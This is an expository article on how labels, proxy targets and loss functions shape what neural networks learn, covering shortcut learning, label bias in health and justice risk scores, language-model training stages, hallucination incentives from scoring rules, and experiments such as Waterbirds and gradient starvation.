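# How labels and training targets shape what neural networks learn, and how that learning can be audited

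## Labels, proxies and correlations: the background

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers use networks to read medical scans, to rank patients or defendants by risk and, in the form of large language models, to write text and code. To train a network, they collect examples, give each one a label, which is the answer they treat as correct, and run a procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. What the network learns depends heavily on which quantity the developers chose as the label and on what else in the examples correlates with it.

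### How training works

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The numbers an input produces inside the network are called activations. The weights start out more or less random, and training changes them in a cycle that repeats many thousands of times.

In each cycle the network receives an example, say a photograph, and produces an output, usually a probability for each possible answer. A loss function then scores how far that output is from the label. For classification the common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. That comes to 0.11 if the probability was 0.9, to 0.69 if it was 0.5, and to 4.6 if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes cost the most. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small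 change would lower the loss, and the procedure moves the weight a small step that way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the average loss over a batch of examples and η is the size of the step.

These small corrections produce features, which are properties of the input that the network can represent and use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine them into patterns such as faces. No programmer specifies these features, which emerge because they help lower the loss. The labels (or, in some methods, rewards) and the loss function make up the training target, which is everything that defines success in training. The designers' intentions affect the corrections only through this target.

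### What it means to learn a correlation

When a property of the input correlates with the label, a network that uses it lowers its loss. The update rule has no term for causes, so this holds whether the property causes the label, results from it, or accompanies it only because of how the data was collected.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify objects by position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on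 shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on new pictures from the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned, and the training data did not indicate which one people intended.

Several rules can fit the same training data, and the architecture and training procedure help determine which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have relied on position. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting the designers built the model for.

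### Sick cows in two barns

In a hypothetical example, a dairy company wants a classifier that identifies sick cows from photographs. Sickness is the target construct, the thing the designers want to predict. The company has no direct record of sickness, but it has the vet's invoices, so its engineers label each photograph by whether the farmer called the vet for that cow within the week. The vet call is a proxy, a recorded quantity used as the label in place of the target construct. The photographs come from two barns, one brick and one timber. The cow's posture, the condition of its coat and the wall behind it are all features.

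#### The wrong label

Farmers are more likely to call the vet for a good milker than for an old cow. Suppose a herd includes 50 sick milkers and 50 sick old cows, and the farmer calls the vet for 45 of the milkers and 15 of the old cows. A network that predicted every call correctly would miss 5 sick milkers and 35 sick old cows, but its accuracy would be perfect when tested on new photographs labelled by whether the farmer called the vet.

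Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this label choice bias in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health-care organisations. Their best-known case is a family of algorithms that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. In their work with dozens of organisations, they found models that predicted the wrong target far more often than models that predicted the right target but did so poorly for some groups. This finding comes from their own casework, so it may not hold elsewhere. Their warning that routine accuracy checks cannot reveal a wrong label applies regardless, because those checks compare predictions with that same label. Detecting the problem requires someone to state the ideal target and evaluate the model against it.

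Proxies of this sort often come from what institutions record. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that most institutional data exist for administrative purposes such as billing. A label closer to the construct may still differ from it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes proxies, which are a different kind of quantity from the target, from labels that are the right kind of quantity but still differ from the target. If the vet examines each cow after the farmer has started antibiotics, the diagnosis records how sick the cow is under treatment. A company deciding which cows to treat needs to know how sick each would be without treatment, which the records don't contain.

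#### The right label, matched by a shortcut

Now suppose a vet examines every cow before treatment and records the correct diagnosis, but the farm moves most sick cows to the timber barn. Of the 100 photographs taken there, 90 show a sick cow, compared with 10 of the 100 taken in the brick barn. The rule "timber wall means sick" gives the right answer for 180 of the 200 photographs without using any information about the cow itself. More photographs from the same two barns would show the same pattern, but the rule would be useless on a farm that doesn't sort its cows this way.

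Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and much of its accuracy came from combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

The two failures need different tests and remedies. A tester can expose the shortcut by changing the barn and still scoring the model against the diagnosis. Exposing the wrong label can be done with the same photographs, but it requires a better measure of sickness than vet calls. Photographs from many more farms would weaken the link between wall and illness, but they would not correct the labels for old cows if farmers everywhere neglect them. One model can have both failures.

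#### The right label, recorded with errors

Records can also be wrong even when they concern the right quantity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with measurements of a person's height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles does not remove this error, because it depends on who is reporting.

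If a clerk on the farm mistypes one diagnosis in twenty at random, the errors mostly add noise. A vet who overlooks lameness in the badly lit timber barn does more harm, because the barn then predicts the error and the network can learn that pattern. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes errors whose rate depends on the true answer from errors whose rate depends on features of the case, such as the barn. With errors of the second kind, accuracy on the recorded label no longer guarantees accuracy on the true one, as *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains using rearrest as a stand-in for reoffence. The line between a recording error and a wrong label is not sharp, since one could call an arrest either a faulty record of an offence or a different quantity altogether. The problem also covers labels that consist of people's judgements, if one treats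 human annotation as a form of measurement, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does.

### What serves as the label in a language model

Language models are trained in several stages, and what serves as the label changes from one stage to the next. The unit of text in every stage is the token, which is a word or piece of a word.

| Stage | What the model works on | What plays the part of the label |
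|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction (pretraining) | Very large amounts of existing text | The token that came next in the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with given responses | Each next token of the given response |
| Preference optimisation | Prompts with two or more responses | A judgement of which response is better |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Prompts, and the model's own attempts at them | A score from a program that checks the attempt |

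Pretraining needs no hand-written labels because the text supplies them. The resulting model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's self-published book, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A freshly pretrained model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", which is a good prediction when measured against the label, since quiz questions tend to come in series.

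Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. People or another model may write the responses. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. In either case, the label is a proxy for a good answer, and it includes the habits and mistakes of the particular demonstrator who wrote it.

Preference optimisation trains a model on whole responses, whereas fine-tuning trains it token by token. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model learns which of several responses is better, and so also what to avoid. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the language model to score highly with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model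 and adjusts the language model's weights so that the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured against the model before this stage. Under both methods, the label records somebody's choice between answers rather than the quality of the answers. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". It also matters whose choices they are, and *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limitations of RLHF.

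Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need stored responses for the model to imitate. The model writes its own attempts and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running tests on the code. In the training recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents, a fixed set of rules passes or fails each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores. Flattery can't affect such a checker, but Verma warns that it can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This single run on modest hardware shows that a training score can hold steady while the performance it should track declines, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

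*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of these stages for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering, then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they could handle. The reasoning version then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, base training took about 47 days and the later stages about nine. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token mix, so a behaviour that appears after fine-tuning may partly come from earlier training. Outsiders can check for this using the data and intermediate models, which the team released.

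### Audits, and the difference between encoded and used

An audit is an examination of a trained model to find out what it has learned. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, which is enough to test the cow classifier by photographing the same animal in both barns and comparing the scores. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the weights or activations and can often alter them. Some auditors also get the training data, and could find the 90-to-10 split between the barns with a simple count, without running the network.

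White-box work in particular depends on the distinction between encoding a feature and using it. A network encodes a feature if an auditor can read it from the network's activations, typically with a probe, a small classifier trained for that purpose. The network uses the feature if changing it changes the output. A probe that correctly identifies the barn from the activations shows that the network encodes the barn, but the barn might still have no effect on the sickness score. A network that processes a whole photograph can carry the colour of the wall through several layers without giving it any weight at the end.

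To show that the network uses the wall, the auditor has to swap the wall in the photograph or edit the activations that represent it. If the new wall also changes the light on the cow's coat, a change in the score could come from the coat. A black-box test can show that the network uses a feature, but it cannot rule out that the network encodes a feature that makes no difference on the photographs tested.

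Neither kind of access lets an auditor identify a wrong label without outside information. An auditor who discovered that signs of age lower the cow's score would still need separate evidence of which old cows were sick before calling that a mistake. This is why Obermeyer and colleagues have their auditors start by asking the people who run the system exactly which variable it predicts. In their worked example, the team answers "risk", and the auditor finds the actual variable only in the developer's promotional material.

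## Theory: what minimising a loss makes of the labels

If a network could represent any function of its input, and training found the lowest possible loss on unlimited examples, a short calculation would give the network's output from the labels and the loss function alone. Real networks don't meet these conditions, but we can use the calculation to identify errors that would remain even with more data, a bigger network or longer training.

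### The output with the lowest loss

Examples with the same input can have different labels. Two patients with identical records may run up different costs, and the network has to give one output for both. Call that output c, the labels Y, and the average label among all examples with this input m. Under squared error, each example costs (c − Y)², and the average splits into two parts:

average of (c − Y)² = (c − m)² + average of (Y − m)²

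The cross term vanishes because the labels' deviations from their own average sum to zero. The second part is the spread of the labels, which does not depend on c, so the loss is lowest at c = m. If three such patients cost 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 dollars, the output with the lowest loss is 3,000, although none of them cost that.

Log loss applies when the network outputs a probability. Let p be the share of examples with this input whose label is "sick", and let q be the probability the network gives to "sick". The average loss is

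−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = p. A perfect learner therefore outputs the probability of the label given the input. With more than two possible labels, it outputs the probability of each one.

Changing the loss function can change the prediction even when the labels stay the same. Under absolute error, raising the prediction c by a dollar adds a dollar of loss for each label below it and removes a dollar for each label above it, so the loss is lowest when half the labels lie on each side. If nine of ten patients with the same record cost 1,000 dollars and the tenth costs 51,000, squared error leads to a prediction of 6,000 dollars and absolute error to 1,000.

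Language models pretrain on log loss at every token, so the ideal model reproduces how often each token follows a given text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive an awkward consequence. Where the training text gives no clue to a stranger's birthday, the model gets the lowest loss on new text by spreading probability over the possible dates. If it then states one of those dates, it will nearly always be wrong. Their main result links the share of false statements a model generates to the errors it would make as a classifier that separates valid statements from random false ones:

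generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The last two terms are small when false answers far outnumber valid ones and the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. Minimising log loss pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no false sentences.

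The result covers only pretrained models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

### When the label is a proxy

These derivations don't involve the target construct. If the designers replace Y with a proxy, the perfect learner outputs the average of the proxy given the input.

Suppose health care costs 1,000 dollars per illness in group A and 700 in group B, where patients have more trouble getting treatment. A network trained to predict cost from the number of illnesses and the group will learn both figures. If it receives only the number of illnesses, and the two groups are equally common at every number, it will learn the average, 850 dollars per illness.

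| Patient | Illnesses | Predicted cost, group in the input | Predicted cost, group not in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 4 | 4,000 | 3,400 |
| From group B | 5 | 3,500 | 4,250 |

With the group in the input, the healthier patient ranks first, even though both predictions of cost are correct.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a proxy as biased if people from different groups with the same score, meaning the best possible prediction of the proxy, have different true outcomes on average. In the example, a score of 7,000 dollars corresponds to seven illnesses in group A and ten in group B, so a care programme that applies one cut-off to the score applies a different health cut-off to each group. Training a separate model for each group, a common way to improve accuracy for a neglected group, can produce this problem because each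 model learns its own group's cost per illness. If care cost 700 dollars per illness in both groups, group A's bills would be lower, but the scores would correctly rank people by number of illnesses.

A second proxy can sometimes reveal bias in the first. Suppose a blood test result depends on how ill a patient is and not otherwise on the patient's group. If patients from different groups have equal risk scores but different test results, then their health also differs, under Mhasawade and colleagues' causal assumptions. Equal test results are weaker evidence that their health is the same, because a noisy test can hide a real difference.

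### What label errors do to the optimum

Label errors change the optimum in a way that one can also calculate. Let p be the true probability that a case is positive. If the people who record the labels miss a share b of the positives and wrongly mark a share a of the negatives as positive, the probability of a positive label is

(1 − b) · p + a · (1 − p)

If labels are flipped at random at the same rate e in both directions, a true probability p becomes (1 − 2e)p + e. When one label in ten is flipped, 0.8 becomes 0.74, 0.2 becomes 0.26, and 0.5 stays the same. As long as e is below one half, the order of the cases and every decision made at a threshold of 0.5 do not change. But the probabilities are wrong. At the one-in-ten rate, a doctor who treats only when the model's probability is above 0.8 would be treating only patients whose true probability exceeds 0.875.

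Errors confined to one group do more damage. Suppose the clinic misses 40% of the positives in group B and makes no other mistakes. A patient in group B with a true probability of 0.8 then gets a score of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That is below the threshold of 0.5 and below the score of a patient in group A whose true probability is 0.5. Dividing the scores for group B by 0.6 would correct them, but the labels are not enough to work out that number.

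Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately created this kind of error in five tabular datasets and two of medical images. They changed a chosen fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, then tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. In other runs they removed members of that group from the training data. They conclude that underrepresentation matters less than researchers usually assume, and that wrong labels can matter far more, especially when input features reveal the group.

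The derivation gives a reason to expect this. Removing people from a group at random makes the estimate less precise but leaves the probability of the label for that group's inputs unchanged, whereas changing labels alters that probability. The network can confine the lower figure to group B only if the input reveals who belongs to it. If it doesn't, and the groups are equally large, patients in both groups with a true probability of 0.8 would get a prediction of 0.64.

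### Why more input can make predictions worse

With a correct label and enough data, an extra input feature cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the network could always ignore it. If the label is a proxy, this holds only for the loss measured against the proxy, and the extra feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* works out when including every available feature backfires in this way.

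To put simple numbers on the paper's example of arrests and offences, suppose heavy policing adds two arrests to a person's record in each period, whatever that person does, and every offence leads to one further arrest. Two people have four past arrests each. The first lives in the heavily policed district and has committed two offences, while the second lives elsewhere and has committed four. If both offend half as much in the next period, the first will commit one offence and be arrested three times, and the second will commit two offences and be arrested twice. A model given only past arrests scores them the same. If it is also given the district, it can predict their arrests exactly, but it then scores the first person higher even though the second will commit more offences.

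The general result compares a simple model with inputs X and a complex one with inputs X and Z. Both are perfect predictors of the proxy Y′, and the comparison is between their squared errors on the true outcome Y:

error of complex − error of simple = G − 2 · average of Cov(complex prediction, Y | X)

G is how much Z improves the fit to the proxy, and it can't be negative. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same X, the complex model gives higher scores to those with higher true outcomes. If the covariance is negative or zero, the simple model is at least as good, and it is strictly better whenever the two models differ. For a single feature that enters the model linearly, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gives a simpler sufficient condition for leaving it out, which is that its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite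 signs when the other inputs are held fixed.

A developer can measure the correlation with the proxy, but estimating the correlation with the true outcome usually requires an assumption. The same paper shows how much the choice of inputs depends on that assumption. It takes rearrests from the records of 25,918 felony arrests in one large US county and simulates reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the district helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and with the same record, while including it helped if they were sufficiently more likely to do so. The simulation therefore cannot settle whether real risk scores should use location.

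Health data allow a more direct test because they record illness as well as cost. The researchers trained one model of future costs on 150 predictors and another on 128 of them, leaving out past costs and demographic variables. They took the patients each model ranked highest and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model identified more such patients at every programme size. The data were a synthetic version of real patient records, built to preserve the relations between the variables.

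Extra features still help as usual when the proxy equals the true outcome plus independent random noise, because the errors average out and do not change the optimum.

### How scoring rules reward guessing

A scoring rule can produce unwanted behaviour even when the labels are correct. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing therefore beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests even without any knowledge, while on open questions the model needs some chance of being right.

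Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error and stating this in the question. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Giving a share t of a point for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

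Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. The follow-up in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The experiment does not measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from such choices.

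The link is tighter when the score is the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate, and proposes that the model state a confidence q with each answer. The reward includes a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between q and 1 if the answer is right, or between q and 0 if it is wrong. The average penalty is lowest when q equals the average of those ones and zeros, which is the probability of being right, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence.

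Penalties for errors can also hinder learning during training, while the model's ability is still changing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error earns −1. A model that is right 20% of the time earns −0.6 on average by answering, so abstaining is optimal, but a model that abstains produces no correct attempts for training to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) reports this "abstention trap" in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Early in training, most groups of attempts at a question contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and the models' accuracy stopped improving or fell. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The formula for t gives the right policy for a model whose knowledge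 is fixed, but a training schedule must also let the model keep learning.

### When labels shape the internal representation

Everything so far concerns the network's outputs. Whether the labels also change its internal features depends on the size of the network relative to the amount of data.

Physicists and mathematicians study this with a kernel, a table of how similar the network's internal representations are for each pair of inputs. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) let the width N, the number of units in a layer, grow while the number of training examples P stays fixed. In this limit the kernel depends only on the inputs. Two photographs of cows would be equally similar inside the network whether the labels recorded sickness, breed or barn. Only the last layer's weights learn, and they combine fixed features into an output. The output still depends on the labels,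 because the prediction for a new photograph is a weighted sum of the training labels, with coefficients computed from the similarities.

The reason lies in a competition between two influences. In their analysis, the probability of a kernel C after training is proportional to the exponential of

−½ zᵀ(C + κI)⁻¹z − ½ ln det(C + κI) − Γ(C)

where z is the list of labels, κ the variance of an assumed noise and I the identity matrix. The first two terms measure how well the kernel accounts for the labels, and they grow with P. Γ(C) is a penalty for moving away from the kernel that the random starting weights produce, and it grows with N. If N goes to infinity while P stays fixed, the penalty overwhelms the rest and the labels drop out. If both grow in proportion, the terms remain comparable and the labels can alter the kernel. Researchers call this the feature-learning regime.

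How the kernel changes depends on the network. In the simplest case, a linear network with one hidden layer, the theory says that only the kernel's overall scale changes, so training on sickness could not make two sick cows look more alike relative to the rest. More flexible theories let individual similarities change. All of these results describe an idealised training process that has reached equilibrium, with training and test data from the same source, so they do not cover a shortcut that fails on data from a new source.

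Adapting features can greatly improve a network's performance. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary networks with matching kernel predictors, whose features stay fixed. On an artificial task built from step-like combinations of inputs, the ordinary networks' errors became orders of magnitude smaller after roughly 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the two performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples.

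Movement in a network's features is nonetheless poor evidence, for an auditor, that the network has learned something from its labels that holds for new inputs. Göring and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with true and with shuffled labels, and a standard measure of how far the kernel had moved did not distinguish between them. On the artificial task the measure did show a difference, but rescaling the network's output removed it while hardly changing the error on new data.

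### The geometry that class labels produce

Labels can have an extreme influence on a classifier's last layer. When developers keep training a classifier after it fits every training label, the last-layer activations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It is clearest when the classes are equally large.

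Suppose the arrows from the mean of the K class points to each point all have length 1, and every pair is separated by the same angle θ. The arrows sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum, K + K(K − 1) cos θ, is also zero, which gives cos θ = −1/(K − 1). The angle is therefore 180 degrees for two classes, 120 degrees for three and about 96 degrees for ten.

Under full collapse, the last layer maps all training examples with the same label to the same point. If the label is the vet's diagnosis, sick cows from the brick barn and the timber barn end up together. If the label is whether the farmer called the vet, a sick old cow whose farmer didn't call ends up with the healthy animals. Earlier layers may still encode the differences. Neural collapse doesn't show that the labels made sense, because it can occur whether or not the network does well on new data, as Göring and colleagues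 note from previous work.

### What fitting the labels leaves undecided

The derivations also explain why correct labels do not prevent shortcuts. Return to the farm where 90% of the cows photographed in the timber barn are sick, against 10% in the brick barn, and suppose a drooping head appears in 80% of sick cows and 20% of healthy ones in either barn. For a cow with a raised head in the timber barn, the probability of sickness is

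(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

For a cow with a drooping head in the brick barn, the probability of sickness is 0.31. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data and flawless diagnoses would give these answers, relying more on the wall than on the symptom. On a farm that doesn't sort its animals and where half of them are sick, the correct probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.8. Using the wall as a shortcut helps minimise the loss on this data, so correcting it requires different data or a different training target.

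If the symptom identified every sick cow without error, the optimum for these photographs would give the wall no weight. If the farm also sorted its cows without error, the symptom and the wall would predict the labels equally well, as shape and position did for the stars and moons, and the loss would not constrain the output for a sick cow in the brick barn.

Finite data leave the same freedom on a much larger scale. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different inputs. If the training set covers 100 of them, 2⁹²⁴ functions agree with every training label but differ from each other on the remaining 924 inputs. Minimising the loss doesn't determine which of these functions a network learns. Researchers measure which ones networks tend to learn by adding a misleading correlation to the data.

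## Experiments that plant a misleading correlation

In these experiments every label is meant to be correct, so a bad proxy can't explain the failures. The experimenter picks a second feature, makes it agree with the label in a chosen share of the training examples, and then tests the network on examples where the two disagree. If the network's answers follow the second feature, it has learned a shortcut. Most of the basic results date from 2018 to 2023, and work from 2025 and 2026 has mainly tested how well those results hold up.

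### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard example, a dataset called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls and pelicans) appear against a lake or an ocean and 5% against a forest. Landbirds have the opposite mix. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

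The combinations of bird type and background form four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the four. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images in the training mix, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A standard image network scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in training, and 60.0% on the worst group. It had therefore learned something about birds, but still relied heavily on the background.

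Sagawa and colleagues found the same gap in two datasets where the correlation was already in the data. In one, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men, and a hair-colour classifier scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. In the other, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" are more common in the contradictory pairs, and the language model BERT scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group.

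On Waterbirds, training accuracy was 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but the way the network had fitted those images didn't carry over to new waterbirds on land. The network also learned them late. After one pass through the data, accuracy on the worst group was about 7%, even on training images, while average test accuracy was already 93.8%. Class imbalance probably contributed to this along with the background. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the images, so a network that can't yet tell the two classes apart is right more often if it predicts "landbird".

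Scores on this benchmark vary a good deal. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.65% for ordinary training, ten points above the original figure, so a small improvement over a published baseline means little. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) retested several correction methods after changing the mix of species within the rare groups. One method, PDE, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original images, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change. The paper also includes results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, since some of the original labels were wrong.

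### Counterfactual edits

Worst-group accuracy compares different birds on different backgrounds. A counterfactual edit is a more direct test because it changes only one feature of a single input. For Waterbirds, the experimenter moves a gull from a water background to a forest and checks whether the model's answer changes from "waterbird" to "landbird".

A program can also search for a small, realistic change that flips the network's answer, and a person then looks at what changed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show two such edits for a classifier of smiling faces. They had added a watermark to every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. The search changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" in one photograph by editing the mouth. In another, it left the mouth alone and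 made the watermark bolder, which is evidence that the classifier used the watermark as a shortcut. The search has to stay close to realistic images because almost invisible noise can also flip a network's answer without revealing anything about the concepts it uses.

### Why the easier feature dominates

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let x₁ describe the background and x₂ the bird, and define the margin as

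m = y · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The log loss for the example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and a training step changes each weight in proportion to

σ(−m) · y · xⱼ, where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ)

The factor σ(−m) scales how much an example changes the weights. It is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. Both weights share this factor, so once the background alone makes an example's margin large, the model learns almost nothing about the bird from that example.

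Suppose both features always match the label, but the background produces larger numbers, with x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Each step changes w₁ three times as much as w₂, and each unit of w₁ adds three times as much to the margin as a unit of w₂. The background therefore contributes nine times as much as the bird. When the margin reaches 3, the background accounts for 2.7 of it and the bird for 0.3. Without the background feature, the bird's contribution would have reached 0.86 in the same training time. For an image of a waterbird on land, the two contributions oppose each other, and the model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.92.

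Exceptions in the training data should counteract this. Suppose 5% of the training examples show a bird on the unusual background. With the weights at these values, their margin is −2.4, so each has a pull of 0.92, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary example. The total pull of the exceptions (0.05 × 0.92) roughly equals that of the ordinary examples (0.95 × 0.05), so the weight on the background stops growing while the weight on the bird continues to rise. A model with only these two weights would eventually rely on the bird. A large network can instead fit each exception using details peculiar to that photograph. The exceptions' pull then vanishes too, which is consistent with the perfect training scores on Waterbirds.

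The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features starving rarer ones of gradient. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens under log loss whenever two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, meaning the same examples contain both. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training.

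In their simplest experiment, which does not rely on those assumptions, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When a small shift let a straight line separate the clouds, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not change this. Penalising large outputs did, because it stops the network from becoming very confident through one feature alone. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that starvation can help, because ignoring the weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant one still predicts the label in new data.

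### Simplicity bias

In the two-weight model, the easier feature is the one with larger values. A feature can also be easier because using it takes a simpler rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. One piece is enough if every positive example lies above zero and every negative one below, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis.

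For a version with images, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They then shuffled one half across the test images, which broke its link to the label. They measured how well the network still ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the digits reduced the score to 0.5. Shuffling the photographs left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' confidence, and this held for four architectures. The photographs could be learned, since one of these architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

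In another test, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, with seven alternating bands, predicted it perfectly. Networks trained only on the complex features scored 100% on new data from the same source. With the simple feature added, they scored about 95%, and shuffling that feature lowered the score to 50%. Most of these networks still fitted more than 99% of the training labels, so they must have memorised examples where the simple feature predicted the wrong label, much as the Waterbirds network did. A perfect learner would have ignored the simple feature, so the drop in accuracy comes from the training procedure.

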